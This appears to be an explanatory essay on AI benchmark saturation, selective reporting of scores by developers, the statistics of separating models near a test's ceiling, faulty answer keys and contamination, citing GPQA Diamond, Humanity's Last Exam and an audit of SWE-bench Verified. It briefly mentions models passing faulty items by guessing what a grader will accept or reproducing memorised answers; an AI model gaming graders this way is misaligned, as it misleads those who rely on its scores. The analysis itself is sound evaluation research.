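# Benchmark saturation and selective reporting of AI test results

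## What does a benchmark score tell you, and who publishes it?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI models. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run benchmarks throughout a model's development. When they release the model, they publish some of the results, usually in a table alongside rival models' scores. Customers and journalists read these tables to judge who is ahead. Regulators use benchmarks too. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) expect them to be fundamentally important when the European Union decides which general-purpose models carry systemic risk under its AI Act.

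Two problems limit what a reader can learn from a table of benchmark scores. The first is saturation, which occurs when the strongest models all score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. The second is selective reporting. Developers decide which results to publish, so the published scores may be a favourable selection from a larger set.

### From 198 questions to 96.0%

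GPQA Diamond is a test of 198 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Vals AI, a company that tests models, says on its *GPQA Diamond* results page that the set contains only questions that expert checkers answered correctly and that at most one of three non-experts got right. One question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences is large enough to tell the states apart. A short lifetime makes a state's energy uncertain, here by a little under a millionth of an electronvolt, and only one of the four options is larger than that.

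The test software sends the model the question with instructions on how to format the answer, searches the reply for a letter, and marks it right or wrong. The search is quite literal, so formatting can affect the score. In tests run by Epoch AI, a research organisation, the model Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing, because it often didn't follow the required format.

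Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right. OpenAI reported an accuracy of 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, or about 190 of 198 questions, for its model GPT-6 Astra in the 2026 announcement *GPT-6 Astra*.

How far could luck have moved that number? A different set of questions of the same kind and difficulty would have produced a slightly different score, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. For accuracy *p* on *n* items it is roughly

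√( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* ).

On a test of, say, 200 questions, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points for a score of 96% and about 3.5 for a score of 50%. Two standard errors either side of 96% gives a range of about 93% to 99%, though the formula is only a rough guide this close to 100%. Testers can repeat the test and average the results, as Epoch AI does with 16 runs for most models on GPQA Diamond. Averaging reduces the error from randomness in the model's answers, but not the error from which questions happened to be included in the test.

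The highest score a model can get in practice may be lower than 100%. If the answer key is wrong for four of a test's 200 items, a model that answers every item correctly will score 98%.

OpenAI printed its 96.0% in a row with five other models. Vals AI ran five of the six itself:

| Model | OpenAI's announcement | Vals AI's runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 96.0% | no score |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 95.3% | 94.4% |
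| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 94.6% | 95.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 92.6% | 93.2% |

For every model with two figures, the figures are less than a point apart, which is reassuring. But Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol are in the opposite order in the two columns, and OpenAI's own table puts the Google model ahead. The two models are only one or two questions apart in either column, and the highest and lowest scores in OpenAI's row differ by about seven questions. A reader can conclude that all six models answer nearly all of these questions, but very little about which model is best.

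### Settings and scaffolds

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the test settings, which include the prompt, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the tools available. On a simple question-and-answer test, the settings have a fairly small effect. Epoch AI found that four common programs for running GPQA Diamond differ in how they word the prompt and how much randomness they allow in the answers. When it varied both for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that was not statistically significant with only 198 questions. The effort setting, which controls how much computation a model spends before answering, made almost no difference to GPT-6 Astra's score. The *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page from the testing company Artificial Analysis lists 96.3% at the second-highest effort and 96.1% at the highest.

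A model's score on tasks that take many steps can depend on its scaffold (some developers call it a harness), the software that gives the model tools, passes it information and manages its steps. The nonprofit ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds on its benchmark ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. OpenAI put 99.9% in the opening of its announcement and explained in a footnote that it had used its own harness with two settings changed. ARC Prize published both figures on launch day, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

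### Who runs the test

A developer presents a model in a release announcement, which is a web post or press release. The developer tests its own model, but the scores it lists for rival models can come from several sources. For the GPT-6 Astra announcement, OpenAI ran the Claude models itself on a medical benchmark, took their results on a computer-use benchmark from the official leaderboard, and on a third test printed Claude scores that reflected modifications described in Anthropic's documents. The GPQA Diamond row has no footnote giving the source of its scores.

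A system card is a longer technical document on a model's tests and risks. It focuses on danger and behaviour. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, includes biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and safeguards. Cards can also include results that would look out of place in a launch post. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, Anthropic calls some safety results mixed and raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

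The developer writes the card, though outside testers sometimes contribute. For the successor model Mythos 5.2, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested an early snapshot and drafted a summary. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the version in the card, so it is stronger evidence than the developer's word alone but weaker than an independent publication.

METR's work also gives an idea of how much testing the public doesn't see. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks from Anthropic. Anthropic released version 5.2 two months later, and in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) counted 15 score lines in the launch table. The two numbers concern different versions, and many of the 212 tests may be of little interest to a customer. A launch post also couldn't reasonably carry 212 rows, so some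 selection is unavoidable, but it matters whether the choice depends on the results.

Public leaderboards rank many models on one page, but their numbers come from different sources. LLM Stats lists 223 models on GPQA, of which 221 have self-reported results and none has a verified one. A match between such a list and a press release does not independently confirm a score, since both may repeat the same reported number. Other leaderboards are published by the benchmark's maker, who runs the test. ARC Prize certifies scores on hidden items and has an academic panel to audit the process, while five AI labs help pay for the benchmark's development.

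Independent testers run models themselves, with consistent settings, and have no model of their own to sell. Epoch AI labels which results it produced and which it collected, shows standard errors, and publishes the full record of most of its runs. Its funding comes mostly from philanthropic grants and donations, with some from commissioned work. Artificial Analysis publishes disappointing results along with good ones. Its report on OpenAI's November release, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), shows no gain for GPT-6.2 Astra on the Artificial Analysis coding index and a three-point fall for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

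However, independent testers depend on developers for access. Artificial Analysis (2026) evaluated Claude Fable 5.1 before its release in cooperation with Anthropic. Fable's safety filter routes flagged requests to an older Claude model, which wrote about 4% of the output in that evaluation, so the score reflects both models. Vals AI published two sets of scores for the earlier Claude Fable 5 to address this problem, according to the article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted counterpart to Fable 5, was not publicly released, and independent testers could not evaluate it.

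### What a developer can choose

A developer announcing a model chooses which benchmarks to show, which settings to use, and which model version or run to report. Each choice can have a legitimate reason but can also make the model look better than it is. The clearest examples are in Chan's 2024 *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, which goes through several launch posts line by line.

Developers choose which benchmarks to report. Anthropic reported Claude 3's results on ten standard tests, and OpenAI's post for GPT-4o, a few months later, included six of them. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o did worse than Claude on the other four. That is a fair question, but the omission alone doesn't settle it, because a developer may also leave out a test that is expensive, out of date or redundant. Developers also publish some results in which a competitor scores higher. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement,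 for example, lists its model at 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a wide-ranging set of expert questions, and Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0%.

The same GPT-4o post shows what settings can do. OpenAI gave the model's score on MMLU, a large test of academic knowledge, as 88.7%. It had instructed GPT-4o to reason step by step, and the figures for the other models came from tests without that instruction. Under the rivals' conditions, Chan notes, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Its lead over Claude 3 Opus shrinks from 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI disclosed the method for its own model in the caption, but a reader had no easy way to see that the others had worked under different rules. Mismatches of this kind persist. In Anthropic's November 2026 table the leading score on a coding benchmark, 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, comes from a run at very high effort, and Franzen points out that the Google model beside it ran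 at medium. (More effort is not always better. At its maximum setting Fable cost far more per task and scored lower.)

Comparing models is complicated because one name usually covers a series of versions. Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with the scores OpenAI had published for the original GPT-4 a year earlier. By then OpenAI offered GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where Chan could find scores for both. Chan still thought it reasonable enough to use a rival's own published figures, and judged from experience that Opus was slightly the better model. A developer can also choose among runs of a single version. OpenAI states that the scores in its GPT-6 Astra tables are "the maximum at any effort", so each row may show the best of several results. The best of several noisy results tends to overstate true performance, an effect statisticians call the winner's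 curse.

### Selection, contamination and fabrication

Developers seem rarely to report results they did not get. Chan concluded that specific claims about benchmark performance are almost always correct, even when the headline around them misleads. Epoch AI checked developers' GPQA Diamond scores against its own runs, using one model per developer. Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch AI measured 84.8%. Mistral reported 48.6% for Mistral Large, and Epoch AI measured 51.3%. Both differences are within about one standard error. This is good evidence that developers report accurate scores on one simple, public test, but weaker evidence for tests that outsiders cannot easily repeat. Larger gaps occasionally appear. Anthropic reported 65% for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in settings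 but could not trace the exact cause because developers often do not publish their prompts.

Contamination occurs when a model is exposed during training to a benchmark's items or answers. It can inflate a score even if the developer publishes every result, and it can happen by accident because training data includes so much of the web. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have encountered those flaws before, so it built a new version of the test from flaws of the previous three months. The model scored 39.0% on that version. The drop does not measure contamination, because the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. But OpenAI published both scores, so selective reporting did not hide any contamination there was.

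Fabricated, contaminated and selectively reported scores each need a different check. An outsider can catch a fabricated score by repeating the test, and new test items can expose a contaminated one. A selectively reported score will pass both checks, since the number is correct and the model may have earned it fairly. To detect the selection, a reader would need the results that the developer left out.

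Saturation makes those omissions harder to judge. Vals AI says it no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new models because the test is saturated, so GPT-6 Astra has no score in the Vals AI column above. A developer might drop the test for the same reason, or might cite saturation to hide that its new model scored two points below the old one, and outsiders can't tell which. Scores on GPQA Diamond are so close together that a drop of this size is mostly noise, so readers lose little when the result is missing. They lose more if a developer calls a test saturated while it still shows real differences between models.

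Replacing a saturated test also gives the developer more choice, because a new benchmark has few published scores from rivals and no standard way to run it. In the GPT-6 Astra announcement, 13 of the 40 rows in the result tables have no score for any other company's model. Several of these are internal safety tests that no competitor could have run, so the missing scores are not a sign of bad faith, but in those rows readers can compare the new model only with OpenAI's earlier one.

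## Why do scores near the ceiling stop separating models?

An item separates two models only if one gets it right and the other gets it wrong. As models improve, the strong ones all answer most items correctly, and those items add the same amount to each of their scores. If two leading models each miss about ten items on a 198-item test, at most about twenty items can separate them.

### The same improvement moves the score less

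Suppose that all *n* items on a test are equally hard, and that a model's chance *p* of getting one right depends on its capability through a logistic function. This is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat near 0% and 100%. Item response theory, a statistical treatment of exams, uses such curves to estimate the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the items together. If a model's capability rises by a small amount *d*, its expected score rises by

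*a* · *p* (1 − *p*) · *d*,

where the constant *a* sets how steep the curve is. The standard error, as before, is √( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* ). Both quantities shrink near the ceiling, but the gain shrinks faster. Dividing the gain by the standard error gives the strength of the signal relative to the noise:

*a* · *d* · √( *n* · *p* (1 − *p*) ).

The table follows one fixed improvement in capability, enough to add five points to a score of 50%, on a 200-item test.

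| Starting score | Gain (points) | Standard error (points) | Gain ÷ standard error | Items needed to match 200 items at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.41 | 200 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.13 | 313 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.85 | 556 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 1.5 | 0.62 | 1,053 |
| 99% | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 5,051 |

Near the ceiling, the score differences between models shrink more than the error bars do, so a short error bar doesn't mean the benchmark separates models well. A benchmark needs about 5 times as many items at 95%, and about 25 times as many at 99%, to separate models as well as it does at 50%.

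When *p* is close to 1, *n* · *p* (1 − *p*) is close to the number of items the model gets wrong, so the resolution of a nearly saturated test depends on the number of errors. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, which means it got about eight items wrong. At that score, the test has roughly the same resolution as a 30-item test on which the model scores 50%.

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard items, so the formula should use the sum of *p* (1 − *p*) over the individual items instead of *n* · *p* (1 − *p*), provided that both models answer the same items and are compared item by item. If a model has a 95% chance on every item of a 200-item test, the sum is 9.5. If it is certain to get 180 items right and has an even chance on the other 20, it still averages 95%, but the sum is only 5. The mixed test has less resolution at the same score because the 180 easy items add nothing to the sum.

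A test that mixes easy and hard items keeps separating models for longer. Suppose a model gets 98% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones. If 200 items are half easy and half hard, they are equivalent to about 108 items that the model gets right half the time. If all 200 are easy, they are equivalent to about 16. But a mixed test can also fail in the middle of the scale. If half the items were trivial and half impossible, every model would score 50% and the test would separate none of them, even though the simple formula gives the best resolution at that score.

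Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* that an average score can't reveal this, because two benchmarks with very different items can give a model the same score. Their experiment also provides a check on the assumption that a more capable model does better on every item. They ran each item 20 times on each of six models, ranked by overall performance, and flagged items on which the stronger models did worse than the weaker ones by more than chance would readily explain. On GPQA they flagged between 48% and 58% of items, depending on the set of models. The models were fairly small, with at most about 32 billion parameters in the main set, and a flag is a reason to inspect an item, not proof of a fault. Still, the logistic curve is clearly an idealisation, and the real signal is probably weaker than the formula implies.

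### Two models on the same 198 items

If model A gets 186 of 198 items right and model B gets 182, their scores are 93.9% and 91.9%, a gap of 2.0 points. The usual way to combine two independent standard errors is to square them, add them and take the square root. This gives the gap a standard error of about 2.6 points, which is larger than the gap itself.

That calculation ignores the fact that both models answered the same items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working with the difference between the models on each item. This pairing reduces the standard error because the same items tend to be hard for different models, and that shared variation cancels. Suppose both models solve 179 items, neither solves 9, only A solves 7 and only B solves 3. The paired standard error is the standard deviation of the 198 differences divided by √198, or about 1.6 points. The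 gap is now 1.3 standard errors, which is still small.

With so few disagreements, an exact test is better. McNemar's test excludes the 188 items on which the models agree and treats each of the other 10 as a coin toss. If the models were equally capable, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3, in either direction, would be about 0.34.

With 10 disagreements, A would need to be right on at least 9 of them to pass the conventional 5% threshold. With five or fewer, no split passes, since even 5 to 0 has a probability of 0.06. A four-item gap can never pass, regardless of how many items the models disagree on. Even a perfect score would be significantly better only than a score of 97.0% or lower on this test, which means at least six missed items.

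In OpenAI's GPQA Diamond row, the highest and lowest of the six models differ by about seven items. If those scores came from single runs, the difference would be statistically significant only if the lower model solved at most one item that the higher one missed. Choosing the highest and lowest models after seeing the scores also makes a chance finding more likely, because six models form 15 pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired method to test several models at once.

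*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) calculates how many items a benchmark needs to detect a gap of a given size 80% of the time, with a 5% false-positive rate, and divides the actual number of items by that number. A ratio below 1 means that the benchmark is too small to detect the gap reliably, though it doesn't mean that the models are equal. Separating A from B would take about 960 items if the pattern of disagreement stayed the same, so the 198-item test has a ratio of about 0.2. Without pairing, it would take about 2,500 items.

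Kotawala found a similar reduction on real leaderboards. Across 40 pairs of models on an early version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, pairing cut the number of items needed by a median factor of 2.15. But even with pairing, a large test may not separate the top models. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has 12,032 items, and 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbouring models in its top ten were still too small to resolve. The count rose to 6 after Kotawala allowed for models tending to get items in the same subject area right or wrong together.

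This kind of grouping can make the standard error much larger. Miller cites MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. A model that fails a problem in one language will often fail it in the others, so the 2,500 items provide less information than 2,500 independent ones would. Allowing for this nearly doubled the standard error in Miller's data, from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled.

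A second way to reduce noise is to ask each question several times. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the smallest gap the test can reliably detect falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 with ten. The example assumes that the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, which puts the average score at 50%, so its figures don't apply directly to a test near its ceiling. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that paired comparison can detect differences several times smaller when randomness in the answers adds more noise than the choice of questions.

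The standard-error formula fails at the top of the scale. A model that answers all 198 items correctly gets a standard error of zero, as if it were certain to answer any other 198 items correctly too. An exact 95% interval would run from 98.2% to 100%. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, also gives zero, because every resample contains only correct answers. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. It finds that bootstrap intervals also perform poorly and that Bayesian intervals are much more reliable.

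All of these methods treat the items as a sample from a larger population of possible items, because people usually want to know how a model will do on questions that are not in the test. The choice of items therefore adds uncertainty. If only these 198 items mattered, we could say that A beat B by four, and the only uncertainty would come from rerunning the models. Few papers do the calculation. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

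### Saturation and stagnation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the top-performing models. Under their definition, the top models' scores must be statistically indistinguishable and approaching the benchmark's ceiling. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated.

The definition of saturation doesn't depend on human performance. Akhtar and colleagues point out that models may still be distinguishable after they pass the human level, in which case the benchmark is still useful. They also don't regard saturation as bad in itself. If the test was good, saturation may mean that models have mastered the task.

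A saturated benchmark needs harder items, while a stagnated one may need more items, better scoring, or just better models. Akhtar and colleagues note that stagnated benchmarks have started to separate models again after advances such as reasoning models. The two conditions are often hard to tell apart, partly because the true ceiling is rarely known.

Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) found a clear case of stagnation in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*. They tested 41 small models on working out what a user wants, such as setting an alarm. No model scored above 80% on MASSIVE, a set of requests to voice assistants, yet none of the 10 pairs among the top five models differed significantly (McNemar's test, p-values from 0.14 to 0.34). They used only 500 items, so a longer test might have separated some of these models.

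Ganesh and colleagues use a simpler rule, which counts a benchmark as saturated when more than half of the models score above 80%. SNIPS, a similar test with only seven possible answers, easily meets it, with 32 of 41 models above 80%. BLOOM-7B averaged only about 21% across all the tests but scored 91.4% on SNIPS, which also suggests that SNIPS has become too easy. But the rule's result depends on how many weak models are in the pool, and the rule ignores the size of the gaps between scores. On 500 items, scores of 85% and 95% are more than five standard errors apart, so a benchmark could be "saturated" under this rule and still separate good models from very good ones.

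*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the saturation threshold at 90% and also uses a more direct measure, the standard deviation of scores among models released around the same time. As it approaches zero, the benchmark stops separating models. But chance alone keeps it above zero. On a 200-item test, the scores of equally capable models with a true score of 95% could still have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so a spread means little until it is compared with this noise. Ulurmak and Kurban likewise conclude that a raw score threshold is not a universal criterion for saturation.

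### A saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues do compare the spread with the noise. They take the scores of the first and the *k*-th best models, normally with *k* = 5, and divide the gap by its standard error:

*R* = ( *s*₁ − *s*ₖ ) / √( [ *s*₁ (1 − *s*₁) + *s*ₖ (1 − *s*ₖ) ] / √*n* ).

The saturation index is then *S* = exp(−*R*²). It equals 1 when the scores are identical and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Values of at least 0.9 count as very high saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 as high, 0.3 to 0.7 as moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 as low, and values below 0.01 as very low.

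Unusually, the formula uses √*n* where the ordinary one uses *n*. Akhtar and colleagues made this change because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. They argue that using *n* would give the largest benchmarks tiny standard errors and artificially low saturation. The drawback is that the formula treats a 198-item test as though it had 14 items.

The choice can change the saturation category. With models A and B from the example as first and *k*-th, *S* is 0.96 (very high saturation) with √*n*, 0.54 (moderate) with plain *n*, and 0.20 (low) with the paired standard error. The two sets of answers are the same in all three cases, and the exact test does not separate the models.

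The index can't use pairing because it works from published totals rather than item-level answers. It also has no term for closeness to the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest observed score as the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling. They acknowledge that a high index can occur at low scores. In effect, the index measures whether the top models have similar scores, and it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation.

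Five of their cases illustrate this. The last column shows the index recalculated from their published gaps and standard errors, with *n* in place of √*n*.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth (points) | *S* as published | *S* with plain *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.01 |
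| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.01 |

The top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2% on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, and about 79% on LiveBench, a broad test that is regularly updated. Yet LiveBench has the higher index. For a given gap in points, a test near its ceiling gets a lower index because its standard error is smaller.

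The published standard errors are also hard to reconcile with the commentary. Akhtar and colleagues write that the 6.7-point spread on TruthfulQA exceeds the evaluation uncertainty, but their *R* of 0.78 means the spread is smaller than the standard error they calculated. They also say Humanity's Last Exam retains strong discriminatory power, but its *R* is 1.23, below the 1.96 they require for a statistical difference. The mismatch arises because they calculate the standard errors with √*n* instead of *n*. With *n*, the gaps are more than four and more than eight standard errors, so their descriptions are right by ordinary statistics.

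There are two reasons to shrink *n*, but neither justifies replacing it with √*n*. The first is that related items carry less information than independent ones. But √*n* overcorrects for this: Miller's clustered standard error for DROP implies that its 9,622 items are worth about 1,000 independent ones, and √*n* would make them worth 98. The better reason is that the index picks out the first and fifth scores after the fact. If five equally capable models had independent scores, the highest and lowest would be about 1.6 standard errors apart on average, for an *S* of about 0.07, so with plain *n* the index would tend to report low saturation for equally matched models. Some correction is reasonable, but this effect doesn't depend on the number of items, whereas using √*n* divides *R* by less than 4 on a 198-item test and by 7 on a 2,500-item one.

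Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their choices affected the results. When they replaced √*n* with *n*, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same category. That share was 23.3% when they ignored the number of items and 48.3% when they used the top three models instead of the top five. The rankings of benchmarks from most to least saturated changed much less, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.92, and most benchmarks that changed category moved to a neighbouring one.

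Replacing √*n* with *n* lowers the index of every benchmark, so, as expected, it changes their order much less than their labels. The index is therefore a reasonable tool for comparing how saturated benchmarks are, or for finding which kinds take longest to saturate. It is a poor tool for counting saturated benchmarks, because the count depends heavily on an exponent that was chosen as a compromise.

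Selective reporting can also distort the gap between the top five scores. Akhtar and colleagues warn that scores on the public leaderboards they used may be incomplete or selectively reported. If a developer withholds a disappointing result, the next model down takes its place in the top five, and the gap widens. Withholding an outstanding result, perhaps because the model is not for public release, may make the remaining scores look closer together than they should.

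### Noise that more items cannot remove

Adding items does not always improve resolution when another AI model grades the answers, because a judge that likes one model's style will tend to favour it on every item. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) studied four benchmarks graded this way. With a single judge, reliability levelled off below 0.8, the conventional standard, however many items the test had. On three of the four, two judges with 30 items did better than one judge with any number. On the fourth, AlpacaEval 2, a single judge needed 153 items to match two judges with 30. The exact limits depend on which judges are in the pool, so a reliability figure means little without their names.

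In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) argues that some ceilings come from the task itself. Majumdar defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the desired output that the prompt can resolve, and proves that no model of any size can exceed it. A fully specified coding task has a ceiling of 1 because the prompt determines whether a program is correct. The ceiling is lower for a short story, since readers want different things from it and the prompt can't resolve those differences.

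Majumdar looked for such ceilings by applying the saturation index to several types of benchmark. The highly saturated maths benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores. Six of the seven writing benchmarks were also highly saturated, even though most of the seven had top scores well below the maximum. Majumdar takes this as a sign of ambiguity that no model can resolve.

That is possible, but the index is weak evidence for it. Its standard error assumes that each item is either right or wrong, but ratings of writing can usually take values in between. Miller notes that the right-or-wrong formula tends to overstate the uncertainty of such scores, and an overstated standard error raises the index. Akhtar and colleagues themselves say that benchmarks with AI judges need a different estimate of uncertainty. The writing benchmarks may well have stagnated, but the cause could as easily be the judges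 or the current models as the task.

Even a fully saturated test produces more information than its scores. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) counts a test item as saturated if the three strongest models from the preceding six months all solve it. The researchers took transcripts of newer models solving such items, where the scores carried no information, and tried to predict from them how capable each model was on the harder items.

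The best method had an AI judge compare transcripts in pairs. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, a baseline using scores alone had 5.3 times the squared error of this method. But the baseline was easy to beat, because it gave every new model the average capability of the older ones, and new models are usually better. In maths and science, the method still failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten half-year periods tested, and it underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025.

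It also needs transcripts that outsiders often can't get. Developers of closed models don't consistently release their models' reasoning, and leaving it out raised the error three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science.

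## How much of the remaining gap is error in the test?

When a model scores 96%, it may have got the other 4% of the items wrong, or some of those items may be faulty. Wrong answer keys and grading programs that reject working solutions lower the highest score a model can get by answering correctly. A grading program can also raise scores by accepting wrong solutions.

Suppose that a share *f* of the items are faulty, and that a model passes a share *q* of the sound items and a share *g* of the faulty ones. Its score is

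(1 − *f*) · *q* + *f* · *g*.

If no model can pass a faulty item, *g* is 0 and the ceiling is 1 − *f*. But a model may pass one by reproducing the official answer from its training data, by making the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, or by guessing what the grader will accept. With 16% of items faulty, a model that solves 98% of the sound items and none of the faulty ones scores 82%. A model that solves 95% of the sound items and half of the faulty ones scores 88%, so the weaker model ranks higher. Once all the leading models solve nearly every sound item, their ranking depends mostly on *g*.

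### Wrong answer keys

Researchers have been finding faulty items in popular benchmarks for years. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contained an error. A group at MIT removed 110 of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when it published a cleaned version in 2025.

The error rate may be much higher in parts of Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, used one of its agents and outside experts to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. It found that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 points) of the official answers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that about half of the answers had support in the literature and that the verdict on the remaining 20%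 or so depended on interpretation.

Ríos blames the organisers' rule of accepting only questions that leading models failed. This rule favours faulty questions. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key and that models can solve 80% of the sound ones. Of every 100 submissions, models will "fail" all 5 faulty questions but only 19 of the 95 sound ones. The error rate among the accepted questions is then 5 in 24, or 21%. Careful review could remove the faulty ones, but expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

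The benchmark's makers report a lower figure in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), putting the rate of expert disagreement on a health-focused subset at 18%. The rate rises to 25% if a question counts whenever a single expert dissents, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's approach. Much of the difference between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the counting rule. Disagreement also doesn't prove error, since published findings conflict on some questions.

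If 29% of the 321 questions are wrong and the rest of the test is sound, about 93 questions are faulty and the ceiling is about 96%. Errors would then explain only a tenth of the gap between Claude Fable 5.1's 65.0% and a perfect score. If the whole test had the same error rate, the ceiling would be about 71%, and errors would explain most of the gap. The FutureHouse review covered only chemistry and biology, so we can't tell from it which estimate is closer to the truth.

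### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In coding benchmarks, the "answer key" is usually a set of software tests. SWE-bench, first released in 2023, takes its tasks from problem reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. The benchmark software then runs tests that the model never sees, some to check the fix and others to check that everything else still works. The tests come from the change the project's developers made to solve the problem, so they suit that fix and may reject a different one that works equally well.

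OpenAI tried to remove such cases in 2024. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 that had no major problem. This set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard item in release announcements. But progress slowed, and the top score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the tasks caused the slowdown.

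The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's older model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of the 138:

- Narrow tests (35.5%, or 49 tasks) insist on details of one particular solution. In one task, the report asks for a diagram tool to read the type labels in Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the report, so a working fix that uses another name fails.
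- Wide tests (18.8%, or 26 tasks) check for things the report doesn't ask for. The developers of the maths library SymPy once fixed three bugs in a function with a single change. The benchmark task describes one of the bugs, but its tests cover all three.
- The other 5.1%, or 7 tasks, had miscellaneous faults.

If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The top score of 80.9% would then be less than three points below the maximum, and faulty tasks would account for about 16 of the remaining 19 points. The slowdown in scores would be a sign that the test was saturated, rather than that models had stopped improving.

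The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which a model had often failed. Faulty tasks are concentrated there for the same reason that they collect in Humanity's Last Exam. If the other 362 tasks are all sound, the error rate for the whole benchmark is 16.4%, still above the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated earlier. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It also leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers. Some, for example, have tests that need network access.

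### Contamination in three developers' models

OpenAI also found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem report doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that the Django web framework had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, which the model had apparently learned from Django's release notes. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the top score had gained in six months.

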